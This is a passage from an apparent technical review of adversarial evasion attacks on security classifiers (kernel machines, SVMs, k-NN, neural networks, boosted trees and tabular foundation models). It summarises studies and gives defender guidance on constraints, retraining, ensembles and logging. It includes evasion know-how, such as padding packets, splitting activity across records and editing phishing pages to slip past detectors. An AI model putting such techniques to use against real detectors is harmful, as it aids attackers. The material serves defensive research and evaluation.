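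Kernel logistic regression with the RBF kernel kept 73.4% accuracy on KMNIST at an attack budget of 40, while a LeNet with adversarial training kept 28.0%. The RBF SVM kept 16.2%, or 3.9% according to a table in the appendix, so an SVM with the same kernel doesn't necessarily share this advantage. Without an attack, kernel logistic regression was less accurate than almost all the other models.

Yadav and colleagues also tested three tabular datasets, one of which, Phishing, contains security data. They used CaFA, an attack that learns from the data which combinations of values can occur. It alters a record and then adjusts the result to match one of those combinations. They compared a fully connected network, kernel ridge regression and a recursive feature machine, which is a kernel machine that learns how much each feature should count, but they did not include an SVM. The table gives accuracy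 after the final adjustment.

| Dataset | Budget | Network | Kernel ridge regression | Recursive feature machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0 | 94.8% | 92.6% | 95.2% |
| | 0.01 | 42.0% | 31.1% | 63.5% |
| | 0.075 | 31.5% | 32.2% | 41.8% |
| Bank Marketing | 0 | 87.8% | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| | 0.01 | 84.3% | 85.7% | 75.0% |
| | 0.075 | 64.6% | 85.9% | 70.8% |
| Adult | 0 | 84.3% | 72.4% | 80.8% |
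| | 0.01 | 64.2% | 51.2% | 38.0% |
| | 0.075 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 30.4% |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that kernel machines are more robust than neural networks on Phishing and Bank Marketing and less robust on Adult. But the most robust kernel machine on Phishing is not the most robust one on Bank Marketing. On Phishing, only the recursive feature machine is clearly more robust than the neural network. Kernel ridge regression, which weights all features equally in its score, as an ordinary RBF SVM does, is less robust than the network at the small attack budget and about as robust at the large one.

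The accuracy of kernel ridge regression on Bank Marketing, before the final adjustment, rose from 89.5% to 91.9% as the budget grew, which is a sign of a weak test. This may be partly because accuracy was measured only on the altered records that obeyed the rules, so each budget has a different set of records. The data may also be a cause, since roughly 88% of the customers declined the bank's offer. A model that nearly always predicts a refusal would therefore be about as accurate, and its predictions would be very hard to change.

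### How far the checks for gradient masking settle the matter

The large leads on images hold only if PGD found most of the evasions. Yadav and colleagues checked this by repeating the attacks with SPSA, which does not use the model's gradient. If PGD had been following useless gradients, SPSA should have done better.

SPSA was a stronger attack than PGD on one family of models, random feature classifiers, which approximate a kernel machine with a fixed set of random features. On KMNIST, the version for the Laplacian kernel kept 84.6% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 8 but only 30.1% under SPSA. Tested with PGD alone, it would have looked like one of the most robust models in the study. SPSA was weaker than PGD against the SVMs and the other kernel machines, and Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models do not mask their gradients.

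The check does not support so strong a conclusion, because SPSA was a weak attack. It averaged only 16 estimates per step, or 32 for kernel logistic regression. For a linear score with 784 pixels, the average of 16 estimates has a cosine of about 0.14 with the true gradient, where 1 means the same direction and 0 an unrelated one. At a budget of 40 on KMNIST, the Laplacian SVM kept 69.2% accuracy under SPSA but 11.4% under PGD, so SPSA missed evasions for more than half the images. A check this weak can expose severe masking, as it did for the random feature classifiers, but not a moderate overestimate of robustness.

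In the same study, giving the Laplacian kernel a shorter length scale, which makes similarity fade faster, generally raised accuracy under PGD. The boundary may have moved away from the images, but this needs a stronger check, because in an RBF SVM a larger γ also makes similarity fade faster and can defeat gradient descent without moving the boundary. Han and Rubinstein's second attack on digit images succeeded against SVMs that had seemed robust because the first attack lowered the scores of several classes together. The cross-entropy used by Yadav and colleagues compares the classes with one another, so it avoids that fault, but not every kind of flat or misleading gradient.

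Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that attacks developed for networks may overestimate the robustness of kernel machines, though they think this unlikely. On the tabular data they used CaFA, which was also designed for networks, and did not run SPSA. A straight-line search from each malicious record towards the nearest benign ones would take little computation and would not depend on the gradient. If it found smaller changes than CaFA did, the kernel machines' advantage on Phishing could shrink or disappear.

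## Which evasions a real file or connection could carry out

Most of the attacks described so far altered a row of numbers, but a real attacker has to alter the file or connection from which the defender's software computes that row. There is no general way to work backwards from a row to a file or connection. Some rows match no possible file, and a file that does produce the desired row may no longer work. A test that doesn't account for this can count evasions that nobody could carry out and miss others that are feasible.

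A single change to a file or connection usually alters several features. Adding bytes to every packet raises a connection's total bytes, its average packet length and its bytes per second. The attacker may want only one of these to rise, and the other increases may make the classifier more likely to flag the connection. elShehaby and Matrawy call these unintended changes side effects, which can help or hurt the attacker.

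### What an attacker can do to each feature

| What the attacker can do | Network example | File example |
|---|---|---|
| set it | the pause between packets the attacker sends | the creation date recorded in a PDF |
| only increase it | the number of connections an infected machine makes | the count of a keyword in a PDF |
| change it only together with others | a connection's duration, which depends on the pauses between its packets | the share of a page's links that are empty, which limits the share leading to other sites |
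| not change it | the size of the victim server's replies | the search rank of the site hosting a phishing page |

The keyword counts come from the add-only PDF test by Biggio and colleagues. Some features change together. For example, elShehaby and Matrawy point out that an attacker cannot lengthen a connection while shortening the pauses in both directions. Similarly, a web page whose links are all empty cannot have 20% of them leading to other sites.

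A feature's place in the table depends on the attack. elShehaby and Matrawy treat features of the reply traffic as beyond the attacker's control because the receiving system determines them. This is true when the receiver is the victim, but when an infected machine contacts its controller, the attacker runs both ends and can change the replies too. The defender should therefore sort the features separately for each type of attack.

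*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, distinguishes between a record that obeys the rules of the data and one that keeps its meaning. An attacker could turn the record (6,6) into (2,1), which occurs in benign traffic, by doing almost nothing on the network. The new record would be valid, but the attack would achieve little. A test on feature vectors can check the rules, but only running the altered file or traffic shows whether it still does harm.

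### One fixed feature changes the ranking

If the attacker has to send a fixed amount of stolen data, outbound volume, the second feature of (6,6), must stay at 6. The attacker can still lower the number of failed connections from 6 to 0.

The linear SVM's score is then 0.24x₁ + 0.32 × 6 − 1.8 = 0.24x₁ + 0.12. The score is still 0.12 with zero failed connections, so the attacker cannot evade this classifier. The small hand-set network's score is max(0, x₁ − 3) + 3 − 2, which never falls below 1, so the attacker cannot evade it either. With one nearest neighbour, the altered record is closer to the benign (0,2) than to the malicious (5,5) when x₁² + 16 < (x₁ − 5)² + 1, which simplifies to x₁ < 1. An attacker who removes just over five failed connections therefore evades k-NN.

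The table also shows the opposite case, in which failed connections stay at 6 and only volume can change.

| Classifier | Smallest ℓ2 change, both features free | Volume fixed | Failed connections fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear SVM | 3.90 | no evasion | 4.875 |
| k-NN, k = 1 | 3.90 | 5.00 | no evasion (a tie at zero volume) |
| hand-set network | 2.83 | no evasion | no evasion |

The network was the easiest classifier to evade when the attacker could change both features. An attacker who can change only one of them cannot evade it, because its score falls below zero only if both features fall. A comparison that lets every feature change can therefore rank classifiers wrongly for an attacker who controls only some features.

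The SVM gives little protection, because an attacker who makes no failed connections could evade it by lowering the volume from 6 to just under 5.625. The assumption of a fixed volume may also be wrong. Each record describes one period of activity, so an attacker could spread the same transfer and the same failed connections evenly over two periods, producing two records at (3,3), which all three classifiers label benign. Before treating a feature as fixed, the defender should check whether the attacker could divide the activity among more records.

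### How constraints enter a test

Bounds and fixed features are the easiest constraints to enforce. After each step, the test restores the original value of every feature that cannot change and moves any out-of-range value to the nearest permitted one. It rounds counts to whole numbers. In each group of one-hot columns, it sets one column to 1 and the others to 0. These corrections can undo an evasion, so the test must classify the corrected record again.

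Equations between features need more care. Suppose a connection has 10 packets in 2 seconds, or 5 packets per second, and a made-up classifier raises an alarm above 4.2 packets per second. Three tests of this classifier give different results:

- An attack that treats the features as independent lowers the rate to 4.1 and reports success, but no connection can have that rate with 10 packets in 2 seconds.
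- If the tester repairs the record only at the end, by recomputing the rate from the other two features, the rate returns to 5 and the attack appears to fail.
- An attack that lengthens the connection and recomputes the rate after each step succeeds at 2.4 seconds, where the rate is 4.17.

The first test counts an evasion that no real file or connection could carry out, and the second misses one that is possible. The attack therefore has to search among valid records, not just discard invalid ones.

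When a rule has no simple formula for repairing a record, an attack can add a penalty to its objective that is zero only when the record obeys the rules, such as (rate × duration − packets)². It can also use projection, which replaces the record with a nearby valid one. Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories*, alternate several PGD steps with a repair that follows the gradient of such a penalty and is guided by a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from real records. They found that this kind of repair can settle on a poor solution if it starts too far from real data.

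### CaFA: learning the rules from the data

The defender may not know all the rules. CaFA, the attack that Yadav and colleagues used on kernel machines, learns some of them from the training records. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) describes the attack's three stages.

The method first searches the data for denial constraints, which are combinations of conditions that should not occur together. On phishing data, for example, it learned that a web address cannot contain more digits than characters. Up to 1% of the training data may break each rule, so that a few faulty records do not prevent the method from finding a useful rule.

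The second stage adapts PGD to tabular data. Each step is proportional to the feature's range, and no numerical feature may move by more than one-thirtieth of that range. At each step, the attack rounds features that must be whole numbers and chooses categories by adding up their gradients over all the steps so far. To find an evasion that changes few features, it then repeats the search, each time freezing the feature that contributed least.

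Finally, a solver frees some of the features, at most half, and looks for values that satisfy all the learned rules.

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested a neural network that was 94.7% accurate on phishing pages described by 10 features. They used rules from an older learning algorithm for this comparison with earlier work. The table gives the share of records that both obeyed the rules and fooled the network.

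| Attack | Rules not used | Rules used |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, tuned | 3.3% | 67.1% |
| CaFA | 77.7% | 87.6% |

Without the rules, 96.7% of the records PGD produced were invalid. Sheatsley and colleagues had earlier reached at most 60% with the same kind of rules and concluded that such rules make models more robust. The higher figures suggest that much of the apparent protection came from attacks poorly suited to tabular data.

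However, a record can obey learned rules and still be impossible. On a set of bank records, the older algorithm's rules accepted 99.1% of the real ones but rejected only 7.9% of those that Ben-Tov and colleagues had deliberately made impossible. The denial constraints accepted 88.3% of the real records and rejected 75.1% of the impossible ones. The 87.6% in the table is therefore only weak evidence about real pages.

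Ben-Tov and colleagues also took 11 real phishing pages that their network detected and tried to make the changes CaFA proposed, editing the pages and their addresses by hand. They succeeded with six pages (about 55%), which looked the same as before and evaded the network. A version of CaFA that only kept the number of changed features small did equally well, so the learned rules did not help here. The rules had missed subtle relationships between the shares of different kinds of links. A test of 11 pages against one network that the attacker knew fully is too small to estimate a general success rate, but it shows that some evasions found on feature vectors can be turned into working pages.

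### TabularBench: known rules and a combined attack

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) uses rules written by people who know what the features mean. Its botnet dataset has 360 rules and 756 features, 432 of which an attacker can change. For example, the number of connections cannot fall, and no packet can exceed 1,500 bytes. The phishing dataset has 63 features and 14 rules, including that a host name cannot be longer than the full address.

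The benchmark combines two attacks. CAPGD follows the gradient and uses penalties and projection to enforce the rules. MOEVA is a genetic algorithm that does not need a gradient. It keeps a population of altered records, combines them and selects those that best fool the model, stay close to the original and obey the rules. Simonetto and colleagues attack only malicious records that the model already detects, and they count an invalid result as a failed attack.

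The table gives accuracy before and under attack for five neural network designs with ordinary training, at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

| Design | Botnet traffic | Malware | Phishing addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.3% → 95.3% | 95.0% → 94.0% | 93.6% → 8.9% |
| RLN | 97.8% → 94.1% | 95.0% → 94.0% | 94.4% → 10.8% |
| VIME | 95.1% → 40.8% | 95.0% → 95.0% | 92.5% → 49.5% |
| STG | 95.3% → 95.3% | 93.0% → 93.0% | 93.3% → 58.0% |
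| TabNet | 96.0% → 0.0% | 99.0% → 97.0% | 93.4% → 11.0% |

Constraints on what an attacker can change do not by themselves protect a classifier. On botnet traffic, attacks that obeyed the same constraints did not lower TabTransformer's accuracy but reduced TabNet's to zero. Adversarial training raised accuracy on phishing addresses under attack to between 56.2% and 91.8%.

Simonetto and colleagues describe the malware models as completely robust, but this conclusion is doubtful. The models' features include the functions a program imports. If these yes-or-no features are coded as 0 or 1, as is usual, adding one import is an ℓ2 change of 1, twice the budget. The 11 to 15 features that Grosse and colleagues added to Android apps amount to an ℓ2 change of more than 3. The malware models may therefore have seemed robust only because the budget was too small for the changes an attacker would make.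 The dataset also has 24,222 features, which makes the search difficult.

The benchmark also compared these results with attacks that ignore the rules. With ordinary training, a model's robustness to rule-breaking attacks was unrelated to its robustness to valid ones. A defender who used rule-breaking attacks to choose a model could therefore end up with one that valid attacks easily evade.

### Decision-based attacks with and without constraints

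Sharma ran HopSkipJump and the Boundary attack without checking whether the altered records could be real traffic. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) measured how much this check matters. They attacked a boosted-tree model trained on the GeNIS network data, using 1,000 records and four features: bytes sent, the longest pause between packets sent, the protocol and the connection state. The model was 99.3% accurate on these records.

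After the attack has finished, the constrained versions round the number of bytes and choose one protocol and one state. The targeted attacks are meant to get the 737 malicious records labelled benign. The A2PM attack is designed for tabular data, so it has no unconstrained version.

| Attack | Unconstrained | Unconstrained, adjusted for validity | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, any change of label | 81.8% | 0.12% | 42.9% |
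| HopSkipJump, malicious to benign | 100% | 0.14% | 48.3% |
| Boundary, malicious to benign | 100% | 0.14% | 12.2% |
| A2PM, malicious to benign | – | – | 84.5% |

The unconstrained attacks put values as high as 247,739 in columns that may contain only 0 or 1. The adjusted figures are the original success rates, scaled down more as distance and rule violations increase, so they are not the share of evasions that are valid.

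Silva and colleagues combine such results into a robustness score from 0 to 100. In the worst case, the model scores 73 when tested with the invalid attacks, which counts as "robust", but only 13 with the valid ones. The invalid attacks produced impossible records and seemed almost harmless once those were discounted. A defender who filtered out the impossible records without running a better attack would have approved a model that is easy to evade.

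The constrained figures for HopSkipJump and Boundary could be too low, because these attacks search without constraints and repair the record only at the end. But all the constrained figures could be too high for real traffic. Switching one category counts as a distance of 2, and the typical distance for the constrained HopSkipJump attack was 4.0, which suggests that it usually changed both the protocol and the connection state. Many network attacks work only over one protocol, and the connection state depends partly on the victim's replies. The constraints ensure that each record has one protocol and one state, but not that the network attack would still work with them. The experiment covered only a tree model, so it can't show how an SVM, k-NN or a neural network would compare.

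### Is evasion of network detectors practical?

In the March 2026 revision of their paper, elShehaby and Matrawy argue that evading network detectors remains impractical, though they do not claim it can never work. They say an outside attacker cannot reach the feature vector, rarely knows which features the detector uses and does not see its outputs. Changes to packets can break the connection or the attack itself, and frequent retraining makes any knowledge of the model outdated.

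Ennaji and colleagues assume the opposite, that attackers have considerable freedom to change their own traffic, though they accept that dependencies between features make this harder. The assumption that attackers get no feedback from the detector also has exceptions. If a detector automatically blocks what it flags, an attacker can learn its decision by checking whether the connection gets through.

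To study retraining, elShehaby and Matrawy trained detectors on network traffic from 2018, retrained them daily on a mixture of old and new records, and attacked them using gradients from the first day's model. The table gives the share of attacks detected under PGD.

| Age of the attacker's knowledge | Linear SVM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| no attack | 100% | 100% |
| current | 0% | 50.1% |
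| one day old | 100% | 89.6% |
| two days old | 100% | 86.1% |

Retraining clearly helped, although the neural network still missed more than a tenth of the attacks. The SVM's complete recovery is surprising, given how well surrogate attacks worked in the PDF experiment by Biggio and colleagues. One possible reason is that different attacks ran on different days in the 2018 dataset, as in its predecessor, so each retraining may have moved the boundary much farther than it would on a network where traffic changes slowly. The attacker could change any feature by any permitted amount, so the experiment does not test whether packets are hard to alter.

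elShehaby and Matrawy also review three attacks that they consider the most practical, and identify a weakness in each:

- Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi (2024) added between 1 and 100 random bytes to packets, with no knowledge of the detector. The traffic stayed valid and malicious, but the effect varied between detectors, and the padding could make an attack easier to detect. Retraining would probably make little difference, because the attack does not use a gradient.
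- Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025) inferred the detector's behaviour from signs such as response times and dropped packets. These signs also vary with network load, and collecting them takes long enough that an administrator may notice.
- Debicha and colleagues (2023) built attacks on a surrogate and changed only the duration, packet count and byte count of botnet traffic. They needed no queries, but they assumed that the attacker had half of the detector's training data.

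Each experiment tests only some of the premises in the dispute:

| Experiment | Premise tested | What the attacker was given | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| retraining, elShehaby and Matrawy | old knowledge loses its value | the full model on the first day, free choice of features | mostly supported |
| botnet traffic, Simonetto and colleagues | rules between features prevent evasion | the model and the rules | depends on the network design |
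| phishing pages, Ben-Tov and colleagues | feature changes cannot become a working file | the full model | contradicted for about six of 11 pages |
| random padding, Apruzzese and colleagues | evasion requires knowledge or feedback | control of an infected machine | inconsistent |

The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. The phishing pages show that some feature changes are feasible for files, though an outsider might not be able to find them. In the retraining experiment, old gradients stopped helping the attacker, but valid traffic might still evade a detector. Settling the dispute for networks would take a single experiment in which an attacker without access to the model tries to get working, harmful traffic past a detector that is retrained as usual. Until then, it is reasonable to treat white-box results on feature vectors as a warning that the decision boundary may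 be weak, not as an estimate of how often real attackers succeed.

### Preferring features that are costly to alter

The defender can also restrict which features the classifier uses. elShehaby and Matrawy describe a score that rates how easily an attacker could alter each feature in real traffic. The defender then trains only on features that are hard to alter, or masks the others. An attacker who guesses that the detector uses common, easily changed features would gain nothing from changing them.

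Suppose again that the attacker cannot change outbound volume in the small dataset. A classifier that uses only volume, and raises an alarm when volume exceeds 3, labels all seven records correctly. It also blocks the one evasion that still worked, which was fooling k-NN by removing failed connections.

The classifier that uses only volume can miss an undisguised attack that all three original classifiers detect. For example, a password-guessing attempt might cause many failed connections but send little data, giving a record such as (8,1). Roy and Minu's models missed DNS beaconing for a similar reason.

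Using fewer features made the malware-detection networks of Grosse and colleagues easier to evade, so reducing the number of features does not in itself protect a classifier. Defenders should remove only the features that an attacker can easily alter, then measure detection of each attack type again at the same false-positive rate.

If attackers can only increase a feature, the defender can keep it and train a model whose score never falls when that feature rises, for example by forbidding negative weights in a linear SVM. Adding keywords or connections then cannot disguise a malicious record. But the model must also flag any record that equals or exceeds a flagged one in these features and matches it in all others. If both features in the small dataset were of this kind, a model that detects the attack at (5,5) would have to raise a false alarm for the legitimate backup at (6,8).

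## Choosing among the three and running the choice

None of the three classifiers withstood every attack better than the other two, so the choice depends on what the defender has to protect. Five questions narrow the choice. The first two can rule out a classifier before training, and the last requires running the attack tests on the remaining candidates.

| Question | Linear SVM | RBF SVM | k-NN | Neural network |
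|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many labelled records are there? | hundreds can be enough, millions are manageable | hundreds can be enough, training slows sharply beyond about 100,000 | several near each kind of attack, searches slow down as records accumulate | hundreds for a small network, millions are manageable |
| How many decisions a second? (multiplications for each, with 40 features) | 40 | 800,000 | 40 million | 4,640 |
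| How fast do the data change? | quick to retrain | slow to retrain on large datasets | new records take effect at once | training can continue from the current weights |
| Who must understand an alarm? | anyone who can read a list of weights | a specialist, since thousands of support vectors may contribute | anyone who can compare the record with its neighbours | a specialist with a separate explanation tool |
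| Which features does the attacker control? | exact radius | upper limit from attacks | exact radius for k = 1, upper limit for larger k | upper limit from attacks |

A linear SVM is a sensible default. The defender should replace it only if another classifier detects clearly more attacks at the same false-positive rate, and still does so when an attacker alters the features they can control.

### Labels and explanations

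The total number of labelled records matters less to k-NN than how many describe each attack, because benign neighbours can outvote a few examples.

The RBF SVM is the first to become hard to train as datasets grow. Training on 100,000 records can involve 10 billion pairwise similarities, which would take up 80 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Doubling the number of records quadruples both figures. A linear SVM or a neural network can instead train on small batches of records.

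Auditors and analysts need different explanations. An auditor can check a linear SVM's rule before release, because the same weights apply to every record. For the record (6,6) in the small dataset, the rule adds 1.44 for failed connections and 1.92 for outbound volume, then subtracts 1.8. An analyst investigating one alarm may learn more from k-NN, which identifies three similar earlier attacks. A network's input gradient shows which features would change the score at one point, but it shows little about how the network scores other points.

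### The cost of one decision

To classify one record with 40 features, a linear SVM multiplies each feature by its weight, which takes 40 multiplications. A network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units takes 40 × 64 + 64 × 32 + 32 = 4,640 multiplications. An RBF SVM with 20,000 support vectors computes the squared distance to each of them, which takes about 800,000 multiplications, plus 20,000 exponentials. Exact k-NN over 1,000,000 stored records takes 40 million multiplications and must then find the k smallest distances.

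On a network with 10,000 new connections a second, these differences determine the choice. If one processor core performs 10 billion multiplications a second, the neural network needs less than 1% of a core, the RBF SVM 80%, and k-NN 40 cores. For a mail filter that handles 10 messages a second, however, k-NN would need only 4% of one core, and the defender could ignore the computing load.

Approximate neighbour search makes k-NN faster by skipping most of the stored records. One common method divides the million records into 1,000 groups of similar records, compares the new record with the centre of each group, and then searches only the ten closest groups. That takes about 11,000 distances, or 440,000 multiplications, which is about one-ninetieth of the computation in an exact search. The exact robustness radius no longer applies to this classifier, so the defender should run the attack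 tests on the approximate version.

Random features do something similar for the RBF SVM. They replace the kernel with a fixed set of randomly chosen functions of the record, and a linear classifier weights their values. The number of multiplications then depends on the number of functions instead of the number of support vectors. With 5,000 functions it is about 205,000, a quarter of the original figure, but with 20,000 there is no reduction. Yadav and colleagues found on images that the random-feature version of the RBF kernel had low accuracy under attack with few functions, and that accuracy rose steadily as they added more. A defender who uses fewer functions to save time may therefore make evasion easier.

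### Updating the classifier as the data change

Traffic and malware change after a model is trained, which researchers call concept drift. Retraining a linear SVM is quick enough to do daily, and the boundary moves only because the data changed. Retraining an RBF SVM takes much longer.

K-NN needs no retraining, but old records continue to affect its classifications until someone deletes them. If a company shuts down its nightly backup, the stored backup records still help an attacker who imitates a backup. Deleting records by age alone could remove the only examples of a rare attack.

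A neural network needs old records mixed in with the new ones when it is updated. elShehaby and Matrawy drew each day's training set at random from all the days so far. An update to any classifier changes its scores, so the defender must set the threshold again.

How quickly performance decays without updates is less certain. In Zaro's tests, splitting the data by time lowered a convolutional network's detection much more than a random forest's. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compared three policies on 23,190 dated samples from five families of Android malware: training once, retraining on every new batch of 50 samples, and retraining only when the data appeared to have changed. It tested an RBF SVM, a neural network, a random forest and boosted trees. Retraining only after a detected change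 was much more accurate than training once. It was slightly less accurate than retraining on every batch, but required training far fewer models.

Their most successful change detector was a one-class SVM, which learns a region that contains most of the records in one batch. It signals a change if the ratio of records outside the region to records inside it shifts by more than a set amount in the next batch. Because it needs no labels, a defender can run it on live traffic.

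The experiment is weaker evidence about how fast a detector decays. The models distinguished one malware family from another, not malware from benign apps. Each learned from only 30 samples per family, and Berruz Chungata and colleagues used the test samples to choose the models' settings. The same 20 samples from the second family made up half of every test set. A model that recognised those 20 could have missed every new sample of the changing family and still scored 50%, so the accuracy figures understate the decay.

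A defender can measure decay by training on the earliest data, freezing the model and its threshold, and plotting detection month by month. *Trident* (2026) describes BODMAS, a malware dataset that records when each sample first appeared, as a standard benchmark for this purpose. It also notes that the usual remedy for drift, in which experts label selected new samples before each retraining, is slow and expensive. Labelling time may therefore limit how often a defender can update any of the three classifiers, including k-NN. A change detector can show when labelling is urgent, but it detects evasion poorly because a disguised record may look like ordinary benign traffic.

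### Comparison with trees and tabular foundation models

A defender who can use any method should also test boosted trees, which fit each new decision tree to the errors of the earlier ones. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models on 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053. CatBoost, a boosted-tree program, ranked first when the study used one tuned version of each model. Neural networks were slightly ahead on average when it combined several differently tuned versions of each. The study included k-NN and a linear model only as simple baselines, and did not test an SVM.

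The benchmark is an imperfect guide for security because Erickson and colleagues excluded data that change over time and scored two-class problems by the area under the ROC curve, not by detection at a fixed false-positive rate. The results of the security experiments are similar but less clear. Boosted trees performed much better than the network in Rajhans and Khawarey's tests, though data preparation may explain part of the gap. In Roy and Minu's tests on behavioural features, the two performed equally well.

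Tabular foundation models, a newer alternative, are large networks already trained on many artificial tables. The defender supplies labelled records, called the context, along with the new record, and the model predicts the new record's class without further training. As with k-NN, the defender can update the model by changing the labelled records. In the 2025 benchmark, one such model, TabPFNv2, performed best on datasets within its limits of 10,000 training records and 500 features. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) lists seven foundation models in the benchmark, up from three at its launch.

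Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked two of these models and seven others on the phishing addresses from TabularBench in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*. The table gives the share of these addresses that some of the models detected. The gradient attack is CAPGD, and the last column adds the MOEVA search.

| Model | Unaltered | Gradient attack | Gradient attack and search |
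|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 97.4% | – | 16.3% |
| random forest | 95.9% | – | 48.3% |
| TabPFNv2 | 97.1% | 47.6% | 25.2% |
| TabICL | 96.7% | 82.9% | 20.2% |
| STG (neural network) | 93.3% | 71.5% | 56.9% |
| RLN (neural network) | 94.4% | 11.5% | 10.6% |

The models that detected the most unaltered phishing were not the hardest to evade. XGBoost had the highest detection rate before the attack, but under attack its rate fell well below those of the random forest and STG. A gradient attack can also make a model look much more robust than it is. It left TabICL's detection at 82.9%, while the search reduced it to 20.2%. Even 20.2% is too high, because addresses altered to fool RLN reduced TabICL's detection to 17.5%, so the attack on TabICL itself had missed some evasions.

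Attackers can also use foundation models. Addresses altered to fool TabPFNv2 reduced XGBoost's detection to 53.1%, and an attacker would not need to train a surrogate to produce them. Djilani and colleagues tried to make the foundation models more robust by adding altered records to their context. On credit data, this raised detection under attack from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%, far below the 81.5% of an adversarially trained STG. They did not test an SVM or k-NN, so their results don't show how the three classifiers compare with these models.

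Kernel and neighbour methods have returned to tabular data in new forms. *xRFM* (2025) describes a method that divides the data with a tree and fits a kernel machine with learned features in each part. The paper reports that the method matches or exceeds the accuracy of the best existing methods and scales to practically unlimited data. ModernNCA, one of the neural networks in TabArena, learns a representation in which records of the same class lie close together, then classifies by proximity. Both can learn to discount useless features, which the older kernel and neighbour methods cannot. However, these accuracy results do not measure resistance to evasion, and Yadav and colleagues left the comparison between kernel machines and boosted trees to future work.

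If detection on unaltered records were the only concern, boosted trees would be a better starting point than any of the three, or a foundation model when labels are few and decisions infrequent. A linear SVM suits cases where decisions must take little compute, the rule must be readable, and the radius, the smallest change that flips a decision, must be exact. K-NN suits a small, carefully maintained collection of records when analysts want to see comparable cases and update the classifier immediately. A neural network is worth the extra effort when the defender plans to use adversarial training. An ordinary RBF SVM is the right choice least often, mainly for moderate-sized datasets on which a linear boundary clearly fails.

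### When a combination helps

A defender can run several classifiers and label a record benign only if they all classify it as benign. Evading this combination requires a change at least as large as the largest of the separate radii, but it may be no harder than evading the classifier with that radius. In the small dataset, a point just beyond (3.66, 2.88) evades all three of the linear SVM, k-NN with k = 1 and the hand-set network, so the combined radius of (6,6) is 3.90, the same as for the SVM alone.

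The combination does help against an attacker who can change only one feature. An attacker who cannot change outbound volume can evade only k-NN, and one who cannot change failed connections can evade only the SVM, so neither can evade all three. Different boundaries are useful when the attacker cannot make the changes that defeat one classifier, or when those changes do not work against another.

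This protection can increase false alarms. If each of three classifiers has a false-positive rate of 1%, the combination's rate lies between 1% and 3%, depending on how often they flag the same benign records. Raising the thresholds to bring the rate back to 1% shortens the radii, so a fair test compares the combination with a single classifier at the same overall rate.

Some defenders may want to save time by sending a record to a slow classifier only if a fast one flags it. This is easier to evade, because an attacker needs to fool only one of the two. With the hand-set network and the SVM in sequence, the radius of (6,6) falls to 2.83, which is the network's own radius.

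Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras, in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*, tested the unanimous rule with three neural networks of different designs. Their attacks could change 22 features, mostly related to timing, by at most 20% each. One attack succeeded 20.1% of the time against a single network and 8.0% of the time against the combination of all three. Across five attacks, the success rate against the combination ranged from 8.0% to 13.9%.

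The attacks' success rate varied widely between kinds of traffic. It was below 1% for botnet flows, but at least 55% under every attack for infiltration, in which the attacker works from a compromised machine inside the network. Infiltration was hard to detect even when unaltered, and a version of the combination that also named the type of attack labelled 88% of unaltered infiltration flows benign. Adding classifiers gives little protection when the features barely distinguish an attack from ordinary traffic.

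Flows altered to fool one network can also fool the others, which further weakens the combination. Of the flows that Zhang and colleagues altered to fool the convolutional network, 70% also fooled the feed-forward network and 47% fooled the third, so at least 17% fooled all three. After they retrained the networks on altered traffic, 81.5% of the flows that had fooled the old combination still fooled the new one, compared with between 40% and 53% for the individual networks.

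The transfer results of Djilani and colleagues suggest testing each pair of models before combining them. Phishing addresses altered to fool RLN reduced the detection rate of TabTransformer, another neural network, from 93.6% to 13.9%, so combining those two would add little. The same addresses reduced the rate of a third network, VIME, only from 92.5% to 86.6%. But an attack aimed at VIME reduced it to 47.1%, and an attacker who knew about the combination would aim at both RLN and VIME. Neither study combined an SVM, k-NN and a neural network, so a defender would have to test that combination with an attack that lowers all three scores at once.

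### What to log and when to test again

For each alarm, the defender should log the feature vector, the score, the threshold, and the versions of the model and the feature extractor. With k-NN, the log should also identify the neighbours, because the stored records may change before an analyst looks at the alarm. With these details, the defender can reproduce a decision and run a new model on old records.

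A defender who logs only alarms will have no record of the attacks that the classifier missed, but finding those attacks by random sampling takes a lot of labelling. If a million flows contain 50 missed attacks, an analyst must label an average of 20,000 random flows to find one. Reviewing records just below the threshold takes less work, but it overlooks attacks whose scores the attacker has pushed much lower. Incident reports and recorded attacks replayed on an isolated network can reveal some of those.

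The defender should also watch for many similar but slightly different records from one source. Attacks that learn from the classifier's answers must send such queries, and those that Zhang and colleagues ran against their combination used about 200 to 42,000 of them. An attacker who builds evasions on a surrogate does not produce this pattern. Malware developers may also test elsewhere, since *Trident* cites evidence that they often submit early versions to public detection tools.

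The defender needs to repeat the attack tests after every retraining and whenever the features, the threshold or the search method changes. Saved evasions make a quick first check, but the defender must also run new attacks against the new boundary. The same tests should measure false positives and the detection of each attack type. The previous version should stay available in case the new one fails.

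Before retraining, someone should check the records that the classifier labelled benign. If the defender adds them to the training data unchecked, any attack that evaded the classifier will be included as an example labelled benign.
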